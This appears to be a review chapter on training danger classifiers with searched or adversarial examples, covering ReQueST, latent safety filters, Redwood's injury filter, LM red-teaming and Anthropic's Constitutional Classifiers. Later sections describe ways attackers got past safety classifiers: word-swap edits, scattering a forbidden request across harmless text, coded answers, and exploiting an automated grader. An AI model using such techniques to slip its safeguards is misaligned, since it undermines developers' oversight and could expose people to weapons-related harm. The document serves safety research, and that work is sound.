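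ReQueST learns a whole task, including which behaviour is dangerous. Its classifier labels each step of behaviour as good, neutral or unsafe, and each class has a fixed reward. In the navigation task below, the rewards are 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe.

### ReQueST step by step

1. An agent acts at random in the training environment. The researchers train a generative model on the recordings, which gives the probability of each starting state and of each next state after an action. Multiplying these gives the probability p(τ) of a whole trajectory τ.
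2. A few labelled demonstrations provide the first training data for the classifier. It is an ensemble, meaning several neural networks that learn from the same labels but start from different random weights. Its prediction is their average.
3. The searcher looks for the trajectory that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ). J measures how useful a label would be, and the weight λ sets how much realism counts.
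4. The user labels every step of that trajectory.
5. The networks retrain on all the labels so far. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, with a separate query for each of four versions of J, until the user is satisfied with the classifier.
6. The agent goes into the test environment. It plans by trying out action sequences in the world model and picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

The term λ log p(τ) resembles the likelihood reward in adaptive stress testing. With λ at 0.1, a query ten times less likely than another has to score 0.23 higher on J to be chosen. But p comes from random behaviour in the training environment, so a query counts as "realistic" if it resembles that behaviour, which may differ a lot from behaviour in deployment.

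### Four kinds of query

The four versions of J look for different things:

- **Uncertainty.** The searcher looks for steps on which the networks disagree, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each network's prediction and the ensemble's.
- **Highest predicted reward.** These are trajectories that the classifier rates as good. If the user labels one unsafe or neutral, it was an error that a reward-seeking agent would have exploited.
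- **Lowest predicted reward.** These are trajectories that the classifier already rates as unsafe. They add unsafe examples to the training set.
- **Novelty.** The searcher moves away from everything the user has labelled so far, whatever reward the classifier predicts.

The uncertainty score measures how much the networks disagree and doesn't count uncertainty they share. If two of four networks give a state a 90% chance of being unsafe and the other two give it 10%, the score is about 0.37. If all four give it 50%, the ensemble's prediction is still 50%, but the score is zero.

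The highest-reward query looks for the classifier's false negatives, but only for dangers classified as good behaviour. Du and Driggs-Campbell's driving search lacked such a query and favoured moments their classifier already labelled dangerous. If every network confidently classifies a danger as neutral, its predicted reward is near zero and the networks don't disagree, so only the novelty query is likely to find it. I think this is the most worrying gap in the method, because a kind of danger that appears in none of the labels could easily be classified as neutral.

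### A test that favours synthetic queries

In the navigation task, an agent moves across a square with a goal in the lower left and a trap in the upper right. Training episodes start in the lower left corner. Test episodes start in the opposite corner, so the agent has to get around the trap to reach the goal.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that could get labels only for states the agent reached in training. One followed the current reward model and the other moved at random. ReQueST's classifier labelled 100% of the unsafe states as unsafe, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines' classifiers labelled none of them as unsafe, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

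This test favored synthetic queries by design. An agent that starts beside the goal almost never reaches the trap, while a synthetic query can be any point on the square. The test also used hand-written rules of motion, set λ to zero, and made each query a single jump from the starting point to wherever the searcher chose, so the perfect score doesn't measure how well a learned world model depicts danger. When training and test episodes started from the same place, ReQueST did about as well as the baselines or worse.

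Reddy and colleagues also compared ReQueST with a sampler that could pick any point on the square at random. ReQueST's only advantage over this sampler was that it learned faster, which suggests that in this task the freedom to ask about any state mattered more than the choice of state. That's unsurprising on a map with two coordinates, where a modest number of random points will land in any fairly large trap.

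Car Racing, a video game with a top-down view of a track, is a more demanding test. The training and test environments are the same, the states are images, and a neural network learned the dynamics from recordings. "Unsafe" means driving off the road. ReQueST's agent earned more reward than both baselines and an agent whose queries came from random driving in the world model. The baselines' queries lacked variety and seldom showed the car off the road. The Car Racing results give the agent's total reward but not the classifier's false negative rate.

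### Which queries helped, and how realistic they should be

Reddy and colleagues dropped each kind of query in turn and also varied λ. Setting λ = ∞ requires every state in a query to follow from the previous one according to the world model. They included a simpler third task, recognising handwritten digits, in which the training environment showed only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment showed only 0 to 4.

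| Task | Best setting of λ | Effect of dropping a query type |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Intermediate | Dropping uncertainty hurt; dropping novelty hurt early and helped later |
| Navigation | 0 (only 0 and ∞ tried) | Dropping uncertainty hurt; dropping any other type alone did not |
| Car Racing | ∞ | Dropping lowest reward hurt most |

The digit task used only the uncertainty and novelty queries, since predicted reward has no use in a one-step classification.

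Searching for states that the classifier already labels unsafe was most valuable in Car Racing, where unsafe examples were scarce. Those queries showed the car leaving the road as fast as possible. A balanced training set needs such cases, though most are probably easy to classify. The uncertainty queries showed the car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down, which is closer to the boundary a classifier has to learn.

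The novelty queries worked less well than intended. In Car Racing, they showed a car standing still, because nearly all the recordings showed it moving. With the digits, they kept producing grainy versions of the same few numerals, which were far from the labelled images by the chosen distance measure but looked much the same. The variety bonus in adaptive stress testing has a similar weakness. If novelty is the main way to find an unsuspected danger, a poor distance measure is a serious problem.

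Unrealistic queries helped with the digits and in navigation, where the test differed sharply from the training environment, but hurt in Car Racing. Reddy and colleagues say this is because training and test states were already similar in Car Racing, and because people would find unrealistic images hard to interpret and label. The second reason is plausible but untested, because a program with access to the true rewards supplied all the labels. They do report that optimised Car Racing queries were incomprehensible even at high values of λ. To fix this, they started each query from a real recorded state and restricted how far the search could depart from the model's predictions.

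Those restrictions make the labels more reliable, but they also keep the search near what the agent has already experienced. Lowering λ gives the classifier examples of less familiar dangers, but with less reliable labels.

### Human labellers in a 3D arena

ReQueST's random exploration can itself enter unsafe states, which defeats some of its purpose. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) replaced both the random exploration and the simulated labeller with people. The agent sees a small arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. In the other, the agent must not touch two red blocks. The distance between the blocks carries its reward signal, so moving them amounts to tampering with that signal.

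Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to go everywhere and do as many different things as possible without falling or touching a block. These 160 person-hours gave about 15,000 trajectories for training the world model. Labelling took another ten person-hours, in two rounds:

1. For 500 short clips of random behaviour, generated by the world model, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped straight to the minimum when it came too close to the edge or a block.
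2. The searcher then generated 200 clips with the highest or lowest predicted reward, and a contractor drew curves for those. This round used neither uncertainty nor novelty.

The baseline was a standard reinforcement learning agent, which learns about the edge by falling off it. It fell more than 900 times even in the best case. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors while exploring. But the standard agent learned to eat all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two.

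This reduction in falls comes mainly from letting careful people do the exploring. The experiments don't separate the contribution of the 200 searched clips from that of the 500 random ones, and the agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 labelled clips. They do show that people can label generated video well enough to train a competent agent. An agent trained on the three labels of the original method, instead of curves, barely managed to eat one apple. It had almost nothing to learn from because only about ten of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, and a rare danger would be just as scarce in random clips.

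Labelling was harder than it had been for a program. The generated video was sometimes blurry, apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips could degrade into a jumble of colours. If no red blocks were visible in the first frame, the world model put some in arbitrary places. The instructions told contractors to give a neutral score whenever a clip was too blurry to follow. This rule is sensible for apples, but it could cause a badly rendered danger to be used as a training example of safe behaviour. World models are likely to render most dangers especially badly because they have seen few examples of them.

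Rahtz and colleagues also found that accuracy on held-out clips poorly predicted how well the agent would do. They say this is partly because the clips didn't necessarily represent the states the agent would reach once deployed. They ended up choosing the reward model's settings by running the agent in the actual arena, which they acknowledge wouldn't be possible in the real world. Measuring a classifier's false negative rate on crashes from its own search presents the same difficulty.

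### Depicting a danger that the model never saw

The contractors' mistakes put some real falls into the world model's training data. To see whether these mattered, Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory that contained an unsafe state, retrained the world model, collected new labels on its clips and retrained the reward model. The agent's safety in the test did not change significantly.

This has a simpler explanation than a world model depicting a danger it has never seen. The contractors gave the minimum score as soon as the agent came close to the edge, and the safe trajectories contained plenty of views from near the edge. The reward model could therefore learn to avoid a strip of safe ground around the danger without any picture of a fall.

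Rahtz and colleagues say that the method relies to some extent on such near-unsafe states, and they give an example that has none. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its grip. They suggest training the world model on dropped plastic cups and hoping that it generalises. Alternatively, the agent might keep to behaviour that people have rated as good, but this fails when the danger lies on the way to the goal, as the red blocks do.

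Later work on robot arms gives mixed evidence. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) fine-tuned a world model named Prophet only on successful demonstrations, and the model still generated realistic failures, such as an arm that stopped short of its target or drifted away after contact. These failures rearrange movements that also occur in successful runs. Predicting that a cup will shatter would be a harder test, because successful runs don't show that physical effect.

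Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how often world models correctly predict failures. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations from some point on (by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early, for instance) and executed the altered versions to see which ones failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a released world model that they had fine-tuned on its official data predicted success for about 80% of 484 verified failures and did no better than chance at ranking successes above failures. On a physical robot arm, a video model fine-tuned only on successes produced success-like predictions for 27 of 30 failures.

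The two results are compatible, since a model can generate some convincing failures and still miss most of them. The second result matters more for a danger classifier. If the world model shows the cup safely on the table when it would really have fallen, the labeller will correctly mark the clip as safe, and the classifier will learn the wrong consequence of that action.

Xu and colleagues repaired their models by training them on the altered demonstrations, including those that still succeeded. On the same simulated tasks, the share of failures predicted as successes fell to 30% for one repaired model and averaged 38% over four. False alarms became more common, with 38% of successes predicted to fail, up from 31%. On the physical arm, the first of two repaired models gave success-like predictions for 10 of 30 failures. The repair carried over partly to two other groups of simulated tasks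 and hardly at all to a third. In that third group, the model predicted failure for nearly everything, so counting only the failures it missed would make it look better than it was.

They also compared the altered demonstrations with failures that the robot's own policy had produced, using equal numbers of failures per task. The altered demonstrations produced a gap between the predicted values of success and failure that was about nine times as large. This is probably because each altered failure starts out exactly like a successful run, so the data show which change in action caused the failure. This result complicates the case for training only on failures in their natural proportions, because constructed failures can teach more about causes, even if they don't show how often each cause occurs.

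### Failure classifiers inside world models since 2025

Most recent work on danger classifiers in world models concerns latent safety filters. A world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, its latent state, and predicts how that state will change. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a failure classifier on the latent state and uses the world model to find the states from which the robot can still avoid failure. The second step matters because a car one metre from a wall at full speed has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing.

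The second step resembles a search, since reinforcement learning runs through many predicted futures. But the failure classifier sets its target, and the labels for that classifier mostly come from recordings:

- *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) assumes an existing dataset with a failure label at every time step.
- *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) trains on observations from a fixed dataset, labelled safe or unsafe.
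- *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) trains its world models on data from a reference controller and takes failure labels from the simulator.
- *When World Models Lie* (2026) trains the filters it uses for comparison on a dataset of successful and failed runs.

The predicted futures can show new ways of reaching a known failure, but they can't add a kind of failure that nobody labelled. *AnySafe* (2025) loosens this restriction by letting a single image define failure while the robot is running. It trains the filter by treating any image from the world model's training data as a possible danger. The robot can then avoid a danger that nobody labelled in advance, provided someone supplies an image of it and the world model represents it well.

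The quality of the latent state also limits the classifier. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish only what the compression keeps. If the latent state doesn't record whether a pan is hot, searching for more examples of burns won't help the classifier recognize the danger.

Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) directly test in *FailureGen* whether generated failures improve a detector. Their two-armed robot picks up a reel of electronic components, passes it from one arm to the other and places it on a stack. They took the motion from a recorded failure, such as a drop, and transplanted it into the opening scene of a successful run. A world model then generated video of what would follow. They kept 75 failure clips from 108 attempts and labelled each by what it showed, because six had turned into a different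 failure from the one intended.

The evaluation used a separate session of real recordings:

| Detector's training | Failures detected, of 36 | Clean runs with a false alarm, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| No training on this task | 25 | 41 |
| 66 real runs | 28 | 5 |
| The same runs plus 75 generated clips | 33 | 0 |

The generated clips improved both columns, which is encouraging because the test failures were real. The numbers are small, though, and Santhosh and colleagues describe the comparison as preliminary. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 41 clean runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 7%. The test also contained only missed pickups, slips and handover drops, the three kinds of failure in the recordings. The clips show these same failures in new surroundings, so the result doesn't measure performance on failure modes absent from the recordings.

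Santhosh and colleagues describe StressDream, a recent search method that adjusts the random noise a video model starts from until the generated future contains a chosen outcome, such as a failure. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searches valid inputs for cases where the world model's predictions are wrong, and checks that the errors persist under different random seeds and small changes to the input. Someone would still have to work out which of these errors hide a danger. Among these recent studies, the classifiers with a clear source of failures learned from recorded or transplanted ones, and the search methods were used for other purposes. ReQueST's full loop, which uses the classifier's weaknesses to choose what a person labels next, remains unusual.

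### Retraining an emergency brake

A classifier can also be part of the system under test. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) studies a simulated car that brakes when a neural network detects a cow on the road. The network learned from road images with and without cows and classified 95% of the test images correctly. A mistake endangers the car only if it leads to a collision, and many don't, such as missing an obstacle that is still far away.

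Their search narrows down the mistakes that matter:

1. Analyse the car as if the network were always right, and find the situations in which it stays safe.
2. Do the same as if the network were always wrong.
3. Take the situations that are safe in the first analysis but not in the second. Only there does the network's answer decide the outcome.
4. Search the images from those situations for ones that the network gets wrong.
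5. Check in the full simulation whether each mistake leads to a violation of the safety rule.

The method found combinations of the obstacle's orientation, sideways position and colour that made the car hit it. Dreossi and colleagues then added misclassified images to the training set and retrained the network in two ways. Both retrained versions were about 92% accurate on held-out images, but the car still hit the obstacle in the adversarial configuration with either one. It was moving more slowly when it hit, because the network detected the obstacle earlier. The paper doesn't report the speeds, so it's hard to say how much harm this would have prevented.

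This is weak evidence against counterexample training in general, because the retraining set seems to have been tiny. The paper describes the added images as the ones the network had misclassified in the original test set. If that set was the 200 images held back from a total of 1,000, then an accuracy of 95% means the network misclassified about ten. The accuracies the paper reports on these counterexamples (0%, 11%, 67%, 77% and 89%) would also fit a set of nine images. The added images also may not have included the configurations that caused the collisions.

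A related experiment in the same paper shows that looking only at accuracy on counterexamples can make a worse network seem better. Dreossi and colleagues changed the training penalty so that it ignored slight errors and applied only to confident mistakes. With one setting, accuracy on the counterexamples rose to 89%, but accuracy on the original test set fell to 50%, the same as random guessing between the two possible answers. The network's average log-loss, a measure of how much probability it gave to the right answers, was also close to that of a network that always answers "50% cow". They acknowledge the loss of accuracy and call the result very preliminary.

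### Choosing training episodes with a failure predictor

A danger classifier can also direct the search for an agent's next training cases. Amirloo Abolfathi, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *CoachNet*, trained a predictor on the past failures of simulated walking and hopping robots, much as Uesato and colleagues had done with their humanoid. After the first five states of an episode, the predictor estimates the probability f that the robot will fail. The episode continues with probability

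min(f^α + μ, 1)

and otherwise the robot starts a new one. The exponent α adjusts for a predictor that runs too high or too low. The constant μ gives every episode some chance of continuing, in case the predictor is wrong. With α at 1 and μ at 0.1, an episode with a 5% predicted chance of failure continues 15% of the time, and one with a 90% chance always continues.

When α is one half and μ is zero, this is the rule Uesato and colleagues used for importance sampling. Amirloo Abolfathi and colleagues gradually raise μ to 1 so that training ends with ordinary episodes, instead of using weights to correct for the distortion.

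On three simulated bodies, agents trained this way failed roughly half as often in tests as agents trained on ordinary episodes for the same number of steps. So training on the failures that the predictor steered towards also helped from ordinary starts. The tests used 50 random starts per agent, which is enough to compare agents that fail often but not to detect a rare failure. The predictor would also need much more work before it could serve as an alarm. In runs that ended well, it gave an average failure probability of 14% to 25%, depending on the body. Scores that high do little harm in training, where they only lead to an extra episode, but an alarm based on them would go off far too often on a robot that fails once in 100,000 episodes.

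## Text classifiers trained on human and automated attacks

A person or a language model can write dangerous text directly, so searching for it doesn't require a simulator. The hard parts are judging whether a text is dangerous, which can't be done with a collision check, and finding dangerous texts that a classifier labels as safe. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on both problems in a project that Christiano had proposed.

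### An injury filter for stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave a language model three sentences from a fan-fiction story and had it write the next one. They counted the new sentence as a catastrophe if it introduced an injury or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it seemed. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. The team used injuries as a stand-in for real catastrophes partly because people can recognise injuries without expert training.

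A second model, the classifier, scored each new sentence for injury. If the score was too high, the system discarded the sentence and the first model wrote another, up to 100 times. The classifier's false negatives were the failures that mattered.

The team could set a very strict threshold because discarding a harmless sentence does little harm in this task. Raters compared filtered with unfiltered sentences, and the team made the filter as strict as it could while staying confident that raters would prefer the filtered version at least 48% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The resulting filter accepted a sentence only if its injury score was below about 0.2%. It rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, a false-alarm rate that would make a warning system in a car useless.

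The threshold accounted for most of the reduction in injuries. About 2.4% of unfiltered sentences introduced an injury. Filtering with the first classifier, before any training on attacks, cut that rate by a factor of about 800, to an estimated 0.003%.

### Three rounds of attack

The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of three sentences and a continuation. Random stories contain few injuries, so the team used rules of thumb to select likely ones, such as the word "sliced" appearing with a weapon and without any food. It then attacked the classifier in three rounds:

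1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it was injurious and the score was below 5%.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the hand-written snippets, and the team kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted.
3. Contractors edited snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and offered replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score.

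After each round, people labelled the new snippets and the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. In the first and third rounds, the team also switched contractors to an updated classifier partway through.

| Source of training snippets | Number | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories, selected for injury | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
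| Edited with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The team removed one ordinary snippet for each attack it added, so attacks made up about 11% of the final training set. Labellers rejected more than half of the hand-written snippets, although the contractors had believed they were injurious. Attacks are also harder to label than ordinary text. In the test data, two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of attack snippets and only 0.4% of ordinary ones.

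Ziegler and colleagues describe an attack that began with a character who expects to search through a hundred bodies in a ruined building. The classifier gave this a 67% chance of being injurious. Fifteen minutes of word swaps lowered the score to 6.6%, and a clause the attacker added by hand raised it to 11%. After 21 minutes the score was 0.34%, though the sentence still mentioned the bodies. Two minutes later it was 0.2%, just below that classifier's strict threshold.

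For training data, though, contractors could stop once a snippet's score fell to 5%, about 25 times the finished filter's threshold. The filter would already have rejected any snippet that scored between that threshold and 5%, so much of the effort in the third round may have gone into cases that were no longer failures.

### What retraining changed

Contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes on average to find an injury that the first classifier missed, and 26 minutes for the last one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. Retraining roughly doubled the time an attack took, but the tool offset most of that gain, since contractors using it against the last classifier needed only six minutes more than unaided contractors needed against the first.

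The last classifier also blocked most of the attacks that had got past earlier versions. Attacks that got past the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that retraining had fixed some weaknesses without introducing many new ones.

The classifiers showed no visible improvement on ordinary text. The team labelled 100,033 random snippets, which included 2,447 injuries. The four classifiers, in order of training, missed two, three, two and two of them. The first and last classifiers each caught one injury that the other missed.

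This test could hardly have detected an improvement. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with an underlying false negative rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%. If retraining had halved the rate, the expected number of misses would have dropped from two to one. Even a perfect classifier would have been hard to distinguish from the first one, since a classifier that misses two injuries on average will miss none about 14% of the time.

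### Redwood's reassessment

Redwood first announced these results optimistically, and later said that its tone had given a misleading impression. It had hoped for a classifier with no failures that anyone could find. In its reassessment, it wrote that training on attacks had not reduced the failure rate on random text or removed egregious failures.

The paper already contained one such failure. After about an hour with the tool, a researcher got the last classifier to accept a sentence in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly, followed by a digression about disguised ships. Finding a similar example after publication took 40 minutes, and the classifier assigned it a 0.10% probability of being injurious.

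The team also found that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of held-out snippets from the editing tool as safe, although people had labelled about two thirds of them injurious. At the strict threshold it caught most of the injurious snippets, evidently because retraining had raised their scores from below 0.2% to somewhat above it. Those scores were still far too low to show that the classifier recognised the injuries.

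Redwood suspected that the classifier had learned to recognize telltale features of the attacks. Sentences edited by repeated word swaps often read strangely, and a classifier can become slightly more likely to flag strange prose without getting any better at recognizing injuries. Attack times rose for both hand-written and tool-made attacks, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because the training set contained both kinds.

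If this suspicion is right, more rounds might eventually help. Once the classifier rejects everything that looks like an attack, attackers have to write passages with injuries that read like ordinary fiction, and training on these would teach the classifier something about ordinary fiction. Redwood stopped well before that point.

The team did not consider the project a clean negative result either. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and about 6,000 injurious attack snippets may be too few for a model of that size. Showing it these snippets several times made almost no difference. Larger models might have understood sentences that this one didn't. When a reader later gave GPT-3 one of the egregious examples and asked it to go through the text step by step, it identified the injury, though nobody had designed that example to fool GPT-3.

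Redwood also came to think it had chosen the wrong kind of catastrophe. A classifier can miss an injury simply because it doesn't understand the story, and using a bigger model would fix that without teaching researchers much about safety. The team proposed studying catastrophes that require competence, such as breaking into a data centre. In the story task, this would mean counting only vividly described injuries and training the story generator itself to avoid them. A weak generator would rarely write such a description, and a generator able to write one should also be able to learn to avoid it.

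### What the contractors had reason to write

Redwood had told the contractors to push the score as low as possible while making sure the snippet still involved an injury. They could disguise a serious injury or choose a milder one, which is usually easier, and both methods produced acceptable snippets. In a typical example, a character says only that someone else made it look easy the day before, which implies that a throat was slit then.

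The reward in adaptive stress testing also doesn't depend on severity. Redwood concluded that its contractors should have had an incentive to find the most egregious failures. But part of the pattern came from a labelling mistake. Labellers had no "unsure" option for the test set, so they had to call many doubtful cases injurious.

Contractors also found simple tactics and repeated them, as the adversary in Christiano's game can. Redwood updated the classifier only once during the third round, so each tactic kept working for weeks or until the round ended. Redwood proposed collecting attacks in many small batches and retraining after each, so that a tactic would soon stop working and contractors would have to find new ones.

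Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the first classifier by labelling random output would cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could produce one for about $8. The gap gives a sense of how far the search had moved from ordinary text, since contractors could write continuations that the story generator would almost never produce. Allowing such continuations makes sense if attackers or unfamiliar conditions might produce similar text in deployment, but it gives no reason to expect fewer failures on ordinary stories.

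### Language models as attackers

Redwood also tried to train a language model to write the attacks. Training required an automatic reward, but the only automatic way to detect injuries was the classifier under attack. Ziegler and colleagues point out that if another model could detect injuries more reliably, they could build the classifier from that model instead. They settled for training two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarding the attacker whenever the two disagreed. Often they disagreed because one classifier had flagged a snippet that contained no injury. The attacker also kept writing similar snippets, and the team abandoned the approach.

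Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had more success with an easier target. They were looking for a chatbot's failures, so they could use a classifier to label them. One language model wrote questions, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier judged whether each answer was offensive. The classifier was trained on conversations in which paid people tried to provoke a chatbot.

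They compared four ways of writing the questions:

- **Plain generation.** The model continued a list of questions to ask someone. Of half a million questions, 3.7% drew an offensive answer, which gave 18,444 failures.
- **Generation from examples.** The prompt also included five earlier questions, chosen with probability proportional to e^(10r), where r is the classifier's probability that the answer was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with r = 0.1.
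- **Fine-tuning.** The model trained on the questions that had worked.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model earned −log(1 − r) for each question, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

With the weakest penalty, reinforcement learning drew offensive answers more than 40% of the time. This made the search eleven times more productive, but mainly through variations on one question. Asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well, so 78% of the generated questions contained the word "invisible". With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those that paid people wrote.

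An attacker can also concentrate on one subject. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023), which ran several rounds of attack, the attacking model tended to switch to easier topics when its attacks rarely succeeded. Some later searches reward variety to counteract this.

Automated and human attackers found different failures. Of the questions people wrote, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from plain generation and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues advise examining small groups of failures as well as large ones, because a failure that is rare among the generated cases may be common in deployment.

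Perez and colleagues trained no new safety classifier, so their study doesn't measure how often one would miss offensive answers or raise false alarms on held-out data. Training one on the study's 18,444 failures would be partly circular because the existing classifier supplied every label. An offensive answer that it missed would enter the new training set as a safe example. Perez and colleagues warn about such misses and suggest lowering the classifier's threshold to reduce them, although this would produce more false alarms. People could remove those false alarms by checking the flagged answers, but to find the misses they would have to read some of the answers that the classifier passed.

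### Training data from written rules

With text, researchers can choose the label before writing the example. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted subjects in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, forbidden subjects include producing restricted chemicals, and permitted ones include school chemistry and the properties of household products.

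The training data came from the following steps:

1. A language model without safety training wrote questions on each subject in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removed answers that were really refusals.
3. Programs and models varied the text by paraphrasing it, translating it or applying known methods of disguising a request, sometimes several at once.
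4. A language model read descriptions of known attack methods and wrote new attacks.
5. The team added a large pool of harmless text, which came from contractors and not from real users.

Two classifiers were trained on this material. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the model's answer as it was generated and could stop the answer partway through.

Engineers using this procedure don't have to wait for rare failures, and they can cover a newly recognised danger by adding a line to the rules. The procedure's coverage depends on the people who write the rules and describe the attacks, just as Kruse and colleagues' search depended on a list of known failure modes. If a danger fits none of the forbidden subjects, the procedure produces no positive examples of it.

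The permitted subjects also affect how much dangerous text the classifiers catch. The team fixes the share of harmless requests that the classifiers may refuse, then sets the thresholds to match. If a classifier gives high scores to school chemistry, the team has to raise its threshold, and more dangerous text gets through.

The first prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version, trained on the chemical-weapons rules with a much longer list of permitted subjects, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The increase was larger for harmless questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs.

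Sharma and colleagues collected 5,681 held-out attacks, disguised in ways that did not appear in the training data. The model blocked more than 95% of them with classifiers and 14% without. The training therefore carried over to new attack methods, which is better evidence of generalisation than Redwood had.

The test has three limits, however. All the attacks sought answers to the same ten dangerous questions, so the test covered only new ways to disguise those questions. The classifier that reads answers did better on these attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues think this is partly because many of the new disguises damaged the model's answers, which made them look more suspicious. The team also set the thresholds using a collection of attacks that seems to have included the held-out ones, although adjusting two thresholds leaves little room for overfitting.

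In a related test with 10,000 attacks, the system failed to block 3.3%. In another 1.17%, the answer revealed harmful information before the classifier stopped it.

More training data, more kinds of disguise and larger classifiers improved the results, but poor attack data could make them worse. Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from an unguarded model, though they note that controlled experiments don't support all of their practical advice.

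Human attackers showed why such a check is necessary. Anthropic invited people to attack the prototype and paid them according to how many of ten dangerous questions they got it to answer. An automated grader compared each answer with a list of expected facts and passed any answer that scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's. The most successful attackers mainly exploited the grader. Some reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others obtained very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected facts.

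The team later gave a random tenth of the attackers' prompts to a model without safety training, and only about 16% produced a harmful answer by the grader's standard. Sharma and colleagues attribute this low figure to attackers changing the meaning of the questions. A training set that labeled all these prompts as catastrophes would therefore consist largely of doubtful or harmless cases.

### Whether further rounds help

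A year later, Anthropic's researchers attacked their own classifiers again and found two general weaknesses (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). Attackers could scatter a forbidden request across harmless-looking text and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the request.

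The team solved this by having one classifier read the request and the answer together. They reused their request classifier without training it specifically for the new role. More attack examples could not have fully fixed the second weakness, because an answer in code can be identical to an innocent one. Latent safety filters have the same limit.

Two later versions needed less computation. One used a small classifier to screen all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to a larger one. The production version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activations. In the table, an attack counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

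| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Rate per million | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The rate fell by almost three quarters, and this no longer required refusing large amounts of ordinary traffic. But the counts are small. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 15% chance that the last had at most one of their 14 combined serious attacks. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had eight serious attacks in 993,000 attempts. If they were as vulnerable as the first, they would have had so few about 4% of the time.

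The conditions also changed between tests. The systems guarded different Claude models, and before testing the third system, the team replaced four of the eight questions and showed the attackers how it would grade answers. It also paid more for attacks that worked on nearly every question, paid less for narrow ones, and added a bonus for more detailed answers. The new payments better matched the danger that Anthropic worries about most, but they make the rates harder to compare because attackers may ignore narrow weaknesses that pay little, leaving fewer of them on record.

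The time needed for an attack did not rise steadily from one system to the next. Four attacks on the first system answered all eight questions, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only such attack on the second system took 100 hours. Serious attacks on the third took an average of 33 hours, and the one serious attack on the production system took 30 hours.

These results support repeated rounds of attack and repair, but they don't isolate the effect of adding attacks to the training data, because the team also changed what the classifier could read, the underlying models and how it combined their scores between versions. More of the same data may have limited value. The probe did no better when trained on more than about a quarter of the available examples, although a probe is a simple formula and may stop improving with less data than a full language model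 would.

Combining different kinds of classifier helped more. The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not in the training data, a stricter separation than holding back individual attacks. The probe performed almost as well as the larger classifier, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. Both were trained on the same examples, but their mistakes were less alike than those of two ordinary classifiers.

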